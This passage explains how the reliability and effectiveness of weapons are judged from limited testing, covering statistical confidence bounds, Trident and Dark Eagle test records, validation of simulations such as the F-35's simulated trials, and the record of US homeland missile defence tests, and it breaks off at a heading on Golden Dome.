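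This reply is strong for errors that someone has identified and measured. It has become stronger on gravity because scientists have mapped the Earth's gravity from space in much more detail since 2002. It is weaker for conditions that no flight has included. Hundreds of launches close together, or the dust and radiation from earlier explosions, could cause errors that nobody has identified.

MacKenzie noticed that people's confidence in measurements of missile accuracy varied with their role, a pattern he called the certainty trough. The people who produced the measurements knew the data's weaknesses and spoke cautiously. People committed to the missile programmes who used the results without producing them were the most confident. Outsiders and supporters of rival weapons such as bombers were the least confident. MacKenzie concluded only that people have to judge whether a test is similar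 enough to wartime use, and that their interests influence the judgement, not that accuracy was a fiction.

According to Holland and Hoover, the problem of bias became prominent only in 1981 and 1982, late in the American debate over where to base a new missile, the MX. The arms control expert Leslie Gelb, disputing the Cockburns' account of what he had told them, wrote that a Soviet first strike would have required a series of extremely difficult assumptions, and that accuracy was a small part of one of them. An unmeasured bias should matter greatly to a planner who needs to destroy nearly every silo at once, but it hardly matters to one who only needs to threaten retaliation.

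### How many successes are enough?

Even for performance on the range, a run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. Suppose each launch succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then *p*ⁿ. The 95 per cent lower confidence bound on reliability is the value of *p* at which a perfect run would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting *p*ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

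| Successes, with no failures | Lower bound on reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Ten successes in ten launches cannot rule out a reliability as low as 74 per cent, though the missile may be much better. For five successes in five launches, this lower bound is 55 per cent. The 48 per cent given earlier for five nuclear tests comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent at each end. One failure in ten launches lowers the bound from 74 to 61 per cent, and a programme that has had one failure needs 93 launches in total to support a reliability of 95 per cent.

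The formula assumes that the launches are independent and representative. Ten missiles from one good production batch provide less evidence about the other batches than ten drawn from the whole force. The Air Force replaced motors and guidance equipment during the half century of Minuteman flights, so all 300 can't be treated as one sample of today's missile. Not every flight succeeded, and in November 2023 controllers destroyed a missile over the Pacific after a fault in flight. Launches to Kwajalein also don't represent a salvo over the Arctic, however many there are.

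Few programmes can afford 59 flights, so engineers also test parts separately. Suppose a missile works only if its motors, guidance and separation system all work, and the parts fail independently. Its reliability *R* is the product of the three parts' reliabilities. The chance that every part passes all *n* of its tests is *R*ⁿ, which is also the chance of *n* flights without a failure. On these assumptions, 59 ground tests of every part without a failure support the same 95 per cent bound as 59 successful flights.

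When some parts have been tested more than others, the least-tested part sets the bound for the whole missile. If engineers have tested the motors 59 times and the guidance 300 times, but the separation system only in 10 flights, that bound is 74 per cent. It therefore makes sense to use flights mainly for what ground tests cannot reproduce, such as stage separation at high speed or the heat of reentry. Ground tests also miss faults in the way the parts work together, so no one relies on them alone.

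Engineers can also use a Bayesian method to count earlier experience. If they judge that the record of an older, similar missile is equivalent to 49 successful flights of the new one, 10 actual successes bring the total to 59. This greatly reduces the number of test flights needed, but the result depends on how well they judged the older record's relevance. That record may provide no evidence about a redesigned part.

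### Britain's failed Trident launches

To use the formula, someone must also decide what counts as a failure. In June 2016 the British submarine HMS Vengeance fired an unarmed Trident missile off Florida towards a target area in the Atlantic, and the missile went off course. The *Sunday Times* revealed this in January 2017, six months after Parliament voted to replace the submarines. The Defence Secretary, Michael Fallon, told MPs that the submarine and its crew had passed their tests and that the deterrent was not in doubt.

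Britain's next launch was on 30 January 2024, from HMS Vanguard, which had just had a refit of more than seven years. The submarine ejected the missile, but the first-stage motor did not ignite properly and the missile fell into the sea nearby. Grant Shapps, then Defence Secretary, was on board. He told Parliament that the anomaly was "event specific" and had no implications for other Trident missiles, and pointed to more than 190 successful tests of the system. He would not explain further, citing national security. The *Sun*, which broke the story, reported that the fault was related to the test equipment and that the missile would have flown on a real patrol.

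Shapps could be right. If equipment that only a test missile carries stopped the motor from igniting, the failure is weak evidence about the missiles on patrol, and engineers should leave it out when they estimate wartime reliability. But his explanation also means that test missiles differ from armed ones in a way that can determine whether they fly. That difference was also present in the successful flights, where in principle it could have hidden a fault.

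Engineers can check whether test equipment caused a failure by reproducing the fault on the ground with the equipment attached, then removing the equipment to see whether the fault disappears. The government may have done this, but outsiders cannot tell. If officials look for special causes only after failures, excusing some and never questioning a success, the recorded reliability rises even though the missile has not improved. The Bureau of Ordnance did something like this when it blamed submarine captains for the Mark 14 torpedo's early misses.

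Britain draws its missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, so most of the 190 successes are American. Shapps gave the number of successes but not the number of failures. If the two British failures were the only ones, the lower bound on the success rate would be about 97 per cent. With six failures it would be about 94 per cent.

Two failures in succession are still surprising. If Trident were 95 per cent reliable, two launches chosen in advance would both fail only once in 400 times. That calculation is weaker here because people noticed this pair because both had failed. The two faults also looked different. But the American record is much better evidence about the shared missiles than about British submarines, crews and test preparations, so these British factors would be the first places to look for a common cause.

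### The Dark Eagle hypersonic missile

Trident has a long record of test flights, while the US Army's Dark Eagle, also called the Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, has made only a handful. Dark Eagle's two-stage rocket releases an unpowered glide body, which can manoeuvre towards its target at hypersonic speed. Its reported range is 1,725 miles. The Navy designed the missile and will also fire it from ships and submarines.

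The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) lists five flights. In October 2021 the booster failed, and defence officials called the event a "no test" because the glide body never had a chance to deploy. That label is reasonable for studying the glide body, but a commander who needed the target destroyed would call the flight a failure. A test of the whole missile in June 2022 also failed. In 2024 a missile launched from a ground stand in Hawaii flew more than 2,000 miles to the Marshall Islands, and launches from Florida in December 2024 and March 2026 succeeded. Three successes in five flights support a lower bound of 19 per cent on the chance of success. If the engineers fixed every fault behind the first two failures, the three later successes support a lower bound of 37 per cent.

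The December 2024 flight was the first successful end-to-end flight with the Army's own launcher and battery operations centre. DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* notes that it was not an operational test and so did not need a DOT&E-approved test plan. "End-to-end" here covers the launch equipment and the flight, and does not imply that the missile destroyed anything resembling an enemy target.

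DOT&E reports that the Navy's initial sled and flight tests in fiscal 2024 did not include realistic targets and so provided "no direct validation of the weapon's lethal effects". (In a sled test, a rocket-driven sled drives the warhead along a track into a target.) The office's previous annual report, quoted in TWZ's *Pentagon Still Unsure About Lethality Of Dark Eagle Hypersonic Missile*, was slightly more favourable. According to that report, one sled test that year had "included some threat-representative targets", and the results were still being analysed.

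Planners need to know what one missile does to a target before they can decide how many to fire. If they overestimate the damage, they will fire too few and the target will survive. Firing more to allow for the uncertainty soon uses up a battery's eight missiles. The Army had also not yet evaluated how the missile, launcher and operations centre would perform under physical, electronic and cyber attack. DOT&E concluded that it had too little data to judge whether the system is effective, suitable or survivable, and it does not expect to have enough until operational tests end between January and March 2027.

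The missiles are scarce. Lockheed Martin can build six or seven a year, about half the Navy's target of 12, according to DefenseScoop (2026). At that rate, 59 flights would use about nine years' production and leave none for the troops. GAO reports that the Navy has also postponed its first flight tests from a Zumwalt-class destroyer, planned for 2025, to 2027. Most of the case for Dark Eagle's reliability will therefore have to come from ground tests and models, with a few flights to check them.

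The design is also still changing. GAO's annual assessment, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, says that the second battery will receive a slightly modified missile, which had not flown by January 2026. The launch that March fell in the quarter planned for the modified missile's first test, but the Pentagon's announcement mentioned only a "common hypersonic missile" and did not specify the version. The third battery's version was still not final in January.

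The Army has gone ahead with fielding its first hypersonic missile battery without waiting for the data. In March 2026 its senior officer for missile programmes, Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, said the battery was within weeks of being fully equipped. According to Bloomberg Government's *Army ‘Very Close’ to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026), this forecast was at odds with the Pentagon's own assessments. In mid-October the Army said it still had training and other work to finish, according to Report's *Bloomberg* (2026). In an interview on 19 November, Lozano called the battery "fully fielded", but UA.News' *US Army says first Dark Eagle hypersonic battery is ready* (2026) notes that he gave no date or place. The Army had originally aimed to field the battery in 2023.

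Lozano's claim and the test office's finding can both be true, because "fielded" means that the soldiers have their missiles, equipment and training, not that the weapon would get through enemy defences and destroy its target. A commander facing a crisis might reasonably prefer eight missiles of uncertain effect to none, as long as nobody plans as though the effect were known. The Army intended to begin an operational assessment, an early look at how soldiers perform with the system, between July and September 2026. DOT&E will classify its report on the results.

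## When can a simulation stand in for a live test?

The Army cannot afford to fire Dark Eagle 59 times, and testers cannot stage a real battle against a capable air force. They fill such gaps with simulation, but Congress does not let it replace operational testing entirely. A major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed an initial operational test, and an assessment based exclusively on computer models, simulation or programme documents does not count as one. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) strongly endorsed this rule, which is now in section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code.

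A programme can satisfy the rule by running some live trials and still base its most important conclusion on a simulation alone. Testers therefore need another way to decide when to trust a simulated result.

### What each kind of simulation keeps

| Kind | What is real | What is simulated | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | People, equipment, weather and terrain | The effect of the shots, and often the enemy | Fighters meet over a range while computers score their missile shots |
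| Virtual | People | Equipment and surroundings | Pilots fly a mission in simulator cockpits |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Some of the equipment | The signals it receives | A missile's seeker follows an artificial target in a laboratory |
| Constructive | Only the data used to build the model | Everything, including people's decisions | A computer runs thousands of raids overnight |

The council's panel used "virtual" for hardware-in-the-loop tests as well as for simulators with human operators. A pilot in a simulator cockpit can still misread a display or hesitate, while a hardware-in-the-loop test preserves the response time of a real component, such as a seeker. Werner (2023), then the test office's chief scientist, reports in *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E* that a dedicated chip can respond to an input in less than a microsecond, while a general-purpose processor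 running the same algorithm may need 50 microseconds or more. Werner concludes that the most detailed simulations need to include real hardware.

Constructive simulations leave out the users, who can affect a weapon's performance more than the physics does. The panel reports that the launch unit of the Javelin anti-tank missile averaged 482 hours between serious failures in one qualification test without soldiers, but only 32 hours in the initial operational test, where soldiers handled it as they normally would. A model built on the first figure would have overstated the launch unit's reliability by a factor of 15, and running it more times would not have corrected the error.

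### Checking a model against measurements

Michael Gilmore, then director of the test office (DOT&E), had seen several models accredited after someone compared simulated and live results by eye and judged them "close enough". He asked the services' test agencies for a stricter comparison in a memorandum, *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation used in Operational Test* (2016).

Testers first state what the model is for, including which of its outputs they will use and over what range of conditions. A model of a missile's flight may predict well where the missile will land but be useless for predicting whether an enemy radar will detect it. Programmers also verify the model, which means checking that the code does what its designers specified, but this cannot show that the specification was right.

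Next, testers collect referent data, the real measurements they will check the model against. Gilmore wanted them to plan this as a designed experiment, varying the conditions to learn which ones affect performance. They also had to say how much of the operational envelope (the stated range of conditions for the weapon's use) the live data would cover.

Comparing a simulation with live tests can mislead if testers choose a poor criterion. The council's panel describes a simulation of the sensor-fuzed weapon, which fires fast-moving pieces of metal at tanks. Air Force testers checked whether the simulation had given a high probability of damage to the tank parts that the real weapon damaged. They did not check whether it had given a low probability to the parts that survived, so a model that predicted damage to every part would have scored very well.

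A model can also pass because there are too few live shots to reveal its errors. Suppose a model predicts that 90 per cent of shots will hit, and four out of five live shots do. A standard statistical test finds no conflict, but it would also have found none if the model had predicted 35 per cent. If the true hit rate were 60 per cent, five shots would expose the model's error only about one time in three. Statisticians call that chance the power of the test, and Gilmore wanted testers to calculate it when they decided how many live shots they needed.

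Experts also review a model's output to see whether it looks reasonable. Gilmore and the panel thought this useful but insufficient, because experts and programmers can share the same mistaken assumption. Gilmore also did not accept good models of each component as proof that the whole model was right. He cared most about whether the components and their surroundings, working together, represented the real system.

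Finally, testers report the size of the error and where the model fails, and officials decide whether to accredit the model for the stated use. If validation fails or the data are too few, the memorandum allows testers to set the model aside and consider fixing it, collect the missing data, or use the results with a clear warning about the unvalidated parts and consider more live tests. The third option is the easiest to abuse, because the person who decides on production may not see a warning in a long report.

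The Pentagon has since built further rules on this memorandum. Werner wrote in 2023 that the office would merge it with a 2017 companion into a single manual that year. The new policy came out in December 2024, when Douglas Schmidt, then the office's director, signed an instruction with five manuals, according to DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Manual 5000.102 covers models in operational and live fire tests. The Department of Defense's accompanying *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) describes methods in detail, including ways to compare simulated and live results, but prescribes none of them. In March 2026 DOT&E announced another overhaul of test policy and manuals, though it still wanted testers to validate models rigorously and continuously.

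### Beyond the live data

All these steps check a model under conditions where live data exist, but testers mostly need it for conditions where there are none. Two models can make identical predictions under the tested conditions and still differ widely outside them.

Imagine a ship that defends itself against anti-ship missiles. In live trials, testers have sent one missile at it ten times and two missiles together ten times, and it has stopped 27 of the 30. Model A assumes that the ship stops each missile with a probability of 90 per cent, however many arrive. Model B assumes the same for the first three missiles, but the ship can guide interceptors against only three at once. Its guns have to deal with any others, and they stop each one with a probability of 30 per cent. The models give these chances that the ship stops every missile:

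| Missiles in the raid | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 81% |
| 3 | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 66% | 22% |
| 6 | 53% | 2% |

Both models fit every live shot equally well. Neither a thousand more trials with one or two missiles nor a million runs of either model would distinguish them. More runs reduce the random scatter in a model's answer but do not change its assumptions. On cost, the council's panel said that a few extra operational trials may provide more information than a large number of model runs.

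The smallest live test that can distinguish the models is a raid of four missiles. The ship is three times as likely to stop all four under model A as under model B, and nine times as likely to do so in two raids in a row. Testers can learn more from each raid by also recording when each interceptor leaves the ship. Under model B, the ship never launches an interceptor at the fourth missile, so a single raid might be enough to tell the models apart. A cheaper first step would be to feed four simulated missiles into the real fire-control computer. This would reveal a limit in the computer, but perhaps not one in the radars that guide the interceptors.

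Even if model A passes, the testers have validated it only for raids of up to four missiles. A ship that could handle five but not six would have passed the same trial.

A real ship's designers would know how many interceptors it can guide. They are more likely to miss a subtler problem, such as software that slows down as the number of targets grows, or debris from one interception that hides the next missile from the radar.

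In his memorandum, Gilmore called it "extremely dangerous" to use a model in conditions where the main physical effects, timelines or threats differ significantly from those used to validate it. Werner was more hopeful, arguing that testers can credibly predict performance outside the tested conditions if they combine a limited number of live tests with firmly established physical laws. He cited Newton, who derived laws of motion for the whole solar system from a limited set of observations. Werner's modern examples were the nuclear laboratories' codes and a NASA wind tunnel, where engineers test small model aircraft and use airflow calculations to scale up the results.

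The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Each interceptor obeys the same physics in a raid of six as in a raid of two, so Werner's argument applies to its flight. But the timeline changes when the ship must deal with six missiles at once, and no law of physics determines how its software and crew will perform. NASA can also check its predictions when the full-size aircraft flies. Werner conceded that real combat may prove a well-validated model wrong, and he wanted testers to be ready to correct their models quickly when it does.

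### The F-35's simulated battles

The F-35 is a stealth fighter built in three versions, for the US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy. Its initial operational test was the most prominent attempt so far to let simulation stand in for live tests. The test team had finished the live part by June 2021. It consisted of 89 open-air mission trials and 75 live weapon events, Schmidt (2024) told a House subcommittee. Pilots flew in groups of two, four and eight, and emulators on the ground imitated the radars of enemy missile batteries.

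The test ranges could not reproduce the newest enemy systems, or as many of them at once as pilots might face in a war. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* mentions both gaps, but the office's public reports do not name the missing systems. To fill the gaps, the Pentagon built the Joint Simulation Environment at a naval air station in Maryland. Pilots sit in cockpits and fly a software model of the F-35, called F-35-in-a-Box, against simulated aircraft and air defences.

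Flights over the ranges supplied real-world data to compare with the simulator's results. Aircraft there use an instrumentation system called Open-Air Battle Shaping, which scores simulated shots as they happen, removes aircraft that have been "killed" and records the fight. Schmidt described its data as essential for validating the simulator. But these flights can check only the simulator's models of what was on the range, which were the F-35 and the emulators. When no range has a particular enemy system, developers have to model it largely from intelligence, and that part of the simulation is the hardest to validate.

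The work took years longer than planned and delayed the decision on full-rate production. In January 2023, Navy Times' *DOD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* reported that the simulator was still not ready. The programme hoped at the time to finish the simulated trials by the end of August, but the test office considered that date at risk because validation might uncover more faults.

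DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from the annual report for fiscal 2023, records that the programme's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. The simulator went into the trials with 65 known deficiencies, which affected the F-35 model, the simulated battlespace and the models of other friendly and enemy systems. DOT&E examined how the testers would work around these deficiencies, judged that the trials would be adequate and let them begin. According to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency, the last trial was on 21 September.

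The test team had completed 64 simulated trials:

- 11 in which the F-35s defended against enemy aircraft
- 22 in which they defended against cruise missiles
- 31 in which they fought enemy aircraft, destroyed air defences and attacked targets on the ground in one mission

Of the 153 mission trials in the whole test, 64 (42 per cent) took place in the simulator, and these had the most modern and most crowded defences. The 89 real missions easily met the legal requirement, but any conclusion about those defences had to rely mainly on the simulator.

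The test office sent its report to Congress and the Pentagon's leaders in February 2024. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March, after nearly thirteen years at lower rates. In a statement that April, Schmidt called the testing adequate to evaluate the aircraft's overall mission capability "in the operational scenarios and conditions directed" in the test plans. In its annual report, the office credited the simulator with making adequate testing possible.

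The test office's findings on the F-35's effectiveness are classified. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a redacted copy of the report, and the group's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* notes that the overall conclusions are blacked out. Outsiders therefore know that the test office thought it had enough evidence to judge the F-35 against modern defences, but not what it concluded.

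The redacted report shows one way a simulated aircraft can differ from a real one. Every F-35A sortie in the test used an aircraft that failed to meet its stealth standard, as did 80 per cent of F-35B sorties. If the simulation's programmers used the stealth value specified in the standard, the simulated aircraft would have been harder to detect than the ones the test pilots flew. The published passages do not include the value they used, which could make a large difference in a trial against dense air defences.

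### Attacking a ship with nobody on board

The US Navy can test a ship's defences under conditions much closer to a real attack. Its Self-Defense Test Ship is a retired destroyer fitted with the sensors and weapons of other ships. Operators steer it by remote control while drones that imitate anti-ship missiles fly at it.

These trials are expensive and involve only a few attackers at a time. The Navy uses the results to check a simulation of the ship's defences, then runs the simulation many times with larger raids and other kinds of missile. It does this to estimate the chance that the ship stops every missile in a raid, which it calls the probability of raid annihilation. The table of models A and B shows this probability.

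The live attacks test the whole sequence from detection to interception, over a real sea whose waves reflect radar signals in ways that are difficult to model. They are good evidence of how well the ship handles one or two missiles. The F-35 programme had no equivalent test against modern air defences, because nobody could fire a modern enemy missile at the aircraft. The ship's tests still use drones in place of missiles, though, and the radars may be mounted at a different height on the test ship than on the ships it represents. Predicting how the ship would handle a larger raid also depends on the simulation. If the real ship behaved like the one in model B, attacks by one or two drones would never reveal it.

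If the Navy did not replace its ageing test ship, it could keep running its simulations but would have no safe way to check them at close range against new missiles or defences.

### Paying for validation

A programme has to budget for live data years before it needs them, because targets, instruments and modified aircraft take a long time to obtain. The test office therefore raises the matter when it reviews test documents, well before any trial. In fiscal 2025, it disapproved such documents over the resources that programmes had provided to validate their models. If a programme relies on a model without paying for the live data, nobody will be able to accredit the model properly by the time trials begin, and officials will have to either delay the weapon or accept the model's results on trust.

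The F-35 programme is facing this problem again. Its simulator now needs a model of the aircraft with newer software, known as 30R08. Testers cannot simply reuse the old model's validation, partly because they have found faults in functions that worked in earlier versions of the software. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, from the fiscal 2025 annual report, gives the planned accreditation date as early fiscal 2027, which began this October. The previous year's plan was fiscal 2026. The programme intended to deliver a first version of the new model before accreditation, after limited checks and without the validation that an operational test requires.

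Live data for the new model are also scarce. The test team needs eight fully equipped aircraft for most missions, and because many are out of service at any time, the programme has to fund about twelve. It has not reliably provided even eight. None of the services has measured the radar visibility of an F-35 in flight since the initial operational test, although the approved test plan requires this. The programme has contracted for only one more delivery of F-35-in-a-Box after the release planned for 2026. The test office calls this "unacceptable" because later software would have no matching model for testing.

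## How is a missile defence judged against attacks that cannot be staged?

The US Navy can test a ship's defences by sending a few drones at it with no crew aboard, but nobody can test a whole country's defences this way. The United States relies on Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) to stop a small nuclear attack by a country such as North Korea. GMD has 44 interceptor missiles in silos in Alaska and California. In each intercept test so far, it has faced a single unarmed missile over the Pacific.

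Satellites detect the launch, radars track the missile, and computers work out where an interceptor could meet it. The interceptor's rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into space. The kill vehicle has to pick out the warhead from spent rocket parts and any decoys, then steer into it. It carries no explosive, so the collision must destroy the warhead, a method called hit-to-kill.

### What the testers decide beforehand

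The Missile Defense Agency, which develops and tests the US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, first tested it against a target with the speed and range of an intercontinental missile on 30 May 2017, according to *MDA Release* (2017). An interceptor launched from Vandenberg in California hit the target, which had been launched from Kwajalein. Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* reports that on 25 March 2019 crews fired two interceptors at one such target, about 50 seconds apart. The first hit the target and the second hit a piece of the debris. In the latest test, on 11 December 2023, the target was a slower intermediate-range missile with countermeasures. According to The War Zone, the test's main purpose was to show that the upgraded system could engage a missile sooner.

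In each case the testers chose the type of target, its route, its decoys and the number of missiles. They also set the launch window and could postpone if the weather was bad or an instrument failed. Much of this is unavoidable, because officials have to clear ships and aircraft from a large area of ocean and position sensors. In a war the attacker would make all these choices and try to keep them secret.

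Critics call such tests scripted. In early trials, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to the target before the kill vehicle took over, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. In *DoD Completes Successful Missile-Defense Test* (2014), Philip Coyle, a former head of the test office, objected that the agency had never tried to intercept a target of intercontinental range. The agency ran such a test in 2017. Coyle also doubted that the kill vehicle in the 2014 test represented the other versions already in the silos, and a successful test of one version cannot show whether it does.

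The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) argues that intercept tests are only part of the agency's evidence. The tests supply data for checking its models, and the agency also runs ground tests, wargames and flights that test sensors. This is a sensible way to use a few expensive flights, but it makes the case for the system depend on the models.

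Scripting also makes a failure more informative than a success. An interceptor that misses under favourable conditions has a problem that would probably matter in war too, while one that hits may still fail against a target its designers did not choose.

### The intercept record

The table leaves out one attempt in 2007, when the target failed and the interceptor stayed in its silo.

| Period | Intercept tests | Official successes |
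|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 8 | 5 |
| 2004–2005 | 2 | 0 |
| 2006–2008 | 3 | 3 |
| 2010–2013 | 3 | 0 |
| 2014–2023 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

One of the twelve successes is disputed. In September 2006 the kill vehicle struck the target a glancing blow without destroying it. Gilmore, then head of the test office, scored it "a hit, but not a kill", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. The Union counted 8 successes in the first 17 tests, and the Pentagon counted 9. With the three successes since then, the success rate is 55 per cent by the critics' count and 60 per cent by the official one.

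Twenty tests are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were independent trials of one unchanging system, 12 successes would be compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true rate between 36 and 81 per cent. But engineers have redesigned parts of the kill vehicle since the two tests of 2004–2005, in which the interceptor never left its silo. Someone who believes the redesigns fixed the old faults could count only the four successes since 2014, which give a lower bound of 47 per cent.

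The Missile Defense Agency often quotes a higher success rate. By 2021 it had counted 92 successes in 112 hit-to-kill attempts, or 82 per cent. That total also includes three systems that mostly defend against shorter-range missiles: the Navy's Aegis ships, the Army's Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) and the newer type of Patriot. Most of their targets are slower than intercontinental missiles, so their successes are weak evidence of how well a defence would stop those missiles.

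### From one interception to the defence of a country

After the 2017 test the agency's director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, said it had demonstrated "a capable, credible deterrent against a very real threat", according to The Washington Times. Official assessments also became more favourable. The Department of Defense's *2014 Report to Congress on the Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)* credited the system with a partial capability against a few simple missiles, and said nobody could yet quantify its performance. A later assessment, quoted by Alert 5, called the capability "limited" and the interceptors unreliable, and said tests were still revealing new ways for them to fail. The Pentagon raised its assessment within days of the 2017 interception, according to *DoD Elevates Counter-ICBM Capacity Assessment* (Nicholas, 2017), which cites a Reuters story. The test office's next annual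 report said the system had demonstrated that it could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, according to CSIS's *DoD Report*.

A single success can justify calling a system "demonstrated", but a commander needs to know how often it would succeed. If the rate were low, the commander would compensate by firing several interceptors at each incoming missile.

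Suppose each interceptor has a 60 per cent chance of success and failures are independent. The chance that all four interceptors in a salvo miss is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6 per cent, so the chance that at least one hits is about 97 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 25 per cent chance of a shared fault that defeats every shot, and that otherwise each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time. One interceptor still succeeds 60 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.8). But firing four interceptors stops the missile only about 75 per cent of the time, because extra shots do not help when the fault is present.

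| Interceptors fired at one missile | Chance of stopping it if failures are independent | Chance with the possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 72% |
| 4 | 97% | 75% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 75% |

At four interceptors per missile, the force of 44 could engage eleven missiles. Assuming a shared fault would affect the whole attack, the chance of stopping all eleven is 75 per cent with independent failures and 74 per cent with the possible shared fault. When the defence fails, independent failures usually let one missile through, but a shared fault lets through all eleven.

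A shared fault could be an error in the software that distinguishes warheads from decoys. The system has already had a shared fault in its hardware. Investigators traced a failure in December 2010 to vibration that upset the kill vehicle's guidance, and every kill vehicle of that version had the same weakness.

The successes in the table rule out a fault that stops every interceptor in all conditions. A fault that appears only in certain conditions, such as when an attacker uses an unfamiliar decoy, is more worrying. If testers included those conditions in a quarter of their tests and fired one interceptor each time, they would see a 60 per cent success rate whether the failures were independent or shared. Even after a thousand tests, they could not distinguish the two cases from the overall count, though engineers might do so by investigating why each shot missed. If the testers left those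 conditions out, they would see an 80 per cent success rate and learn nothing about the fault. An enemy who discovered the fault would exploit it in every attack, rather than in the quarter of cases that the tests included.

Firing two interceptors at the same target is more revealing. If failures are independent, exactly one of the two hits in 48 per cent of trials. With the possible shared fault, this happens in only 24 per cent, because the two more often succeed or fail together. Testers would still need roughly 25 such trials to distinguish the two cases with reasonable confidence. GMD has had one, in 2019, and the target was already in pieces when the second interceptor reached it, so that interceptor had a different task from the first.

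### The test office's assessment for fiscal 2025

DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of its March 2026 annual report, covers GMD, the regional defences, and the sensors and command network that connect them. Much as in earlier years, it finds that the system has demonstrated that it can defend the homeland against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures and ranges above 3,000 kilometres. This finding applies only when all the system's sensors are supporting the interceptors. The system did not attempt an intercept during the year covered. In June 2025, a new radar in Alaska tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile, and GMD simulated the interception.

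The office found that flight tests, ground tests and detailed simulations had all covered too narrow a range of countermeasures, electronic attack, raid sizes and debris. Debris matters because a successful hit leaves a cloud of fragments, and radars and later kill vehicles have to find any remaining warheads among them. A test with one target and one interceptor does not include this search, because it ends once the target is hit. Tests of the regional systems have been larger, but still much smaller than a real raid. In one exercise described in the previous year's chapter of the DOT&E report, the defenders faced two ballistic and two cruise missile targets at once.

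Simulation could cover bigger raids if the models were good enough. The agency now gets more of them independently accredited, but DOT&E still found significant gaps. Nobody had validated the models of debris after an interception, and Patriot had no accredited model. DOT&E attributes part of the problem to the flight tests, which the agency often designs to demonstrate a particular new feature rather than to be realistic. This leaves the models without the referent data needed to validate them. Enemy missiles are also changing faster than the agency can build targets and models to represent them.

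The agency's main ground tests are hardware-in-the-loop tests, which have to run in real time, and the agency has sometimes struggled to keep them doing so as the models become more complex. To complement these tests, it was developing a fully digital simulation of the whole system, which could run many different raids and estimate how often the defence would stop them. *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* (Sherman, 2025) reported that the agency removed the simulation's funding in fiscal 2024. The agency had restored none of it by the end of fiscal 2025. The test office concludes that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool.

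The simulation would have been no more accurate than its models of debris and decoys. But without it, the evidence consists of results for separate parts and a few combinations of them, and there is no accepted way to use these to calculate the probability of defending the country.

In December 2024 DOT&E also rejected the agency's master test plan because it lacked the resources for future flight tests. The agency has since secured the money to replace one of its two ageing test ships and part of the money to replace the other, which resolves one of the main objections. The agency does not expect the new ships to be fully operational until fiscal 2030 and 2031.

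### What Iran's missiles added

Iran has launched attacks on Israel that no test range could stage. Collins (2026), a lieutenant general who directs the Missile Defense Agency, listed them in written testimony to a House subcommittee. On 13 April 2024, Iran launched more than 100 ballistic missiles, over 150 attack drones and 30 cruise missiles. On 1 October, it fired more than 200 ballistic missiles. It attacked again in the 12-day war of June 2025 and in March 2026, during an American operation called Epic Fury.

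The defenders did not control the timing, the targets or the number of missiles. Israeli systems, THAAD batteries and Aegis destroyers worked together against raids far larger than any in the test programme, and the crews used hundreds of THAAD interceptors. According to Collins, the command network let some defenders fire at missiles beyond the range of their own radars. In an earlier statement to the Senate, Collins said that Aegis had worked outside its design requirements, something testers seldom get to learn about a system. The agency has used the combat data to change software and choose features for future tests.

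In the Heritage Foundation essay *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, Peters (2026) takes combat in the Middle East and Ukraine as proof that American missile defence is "second to none". For regional defence, there is a good case that the missile raids in those conflicts were better evidence than the earlier tests. They make it very unlikely that a shared fault disables these systems whenever many missiles arrive together.

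How well the systems performed is harder to judge. Collins wrote that the defenders defeated the attacks and that the network was "performing exactly as intended", but he did not say how many interceptors missed or how many missiles got through. Some missiles hit Israel in October 2024 and June 2025. The test office was more reserved, finding that Patriot showed "some capability" against a raid when Iran fired at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in June 2025. The office also wants proper operational tests of the software updates made since the fighting, because part of the combat record comes from older versions.

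The gap is wider for homeland defence. GMD fired no interceptors in any of these attacks. An intercontinental warhead travels roughly twice as fast as the medium-range missiles that Iran fired at Israel and spends longer in space, where a light decoy can travel alongside a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow the decoy. The combat included the first wartime use of the SM-3 Block IIA, a naval interceptor that had hit an intercontinental-class target in a 2020 test. That test makes it more relevant to homeland defence than the other weapons used, but its targets in combat had much shorter ranges.

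The standard of success differs as well. A defence that stops 90 per cent of 200 missiles lets 20 through. A country can survive 20 conventional missiles, but 20 nuclear warheads could destroy 20 cities. Defenders in the Middle East also did not have to track missiles through the effects of nuclear explosions, which can disrupt radar and communications.

### Golden Dome

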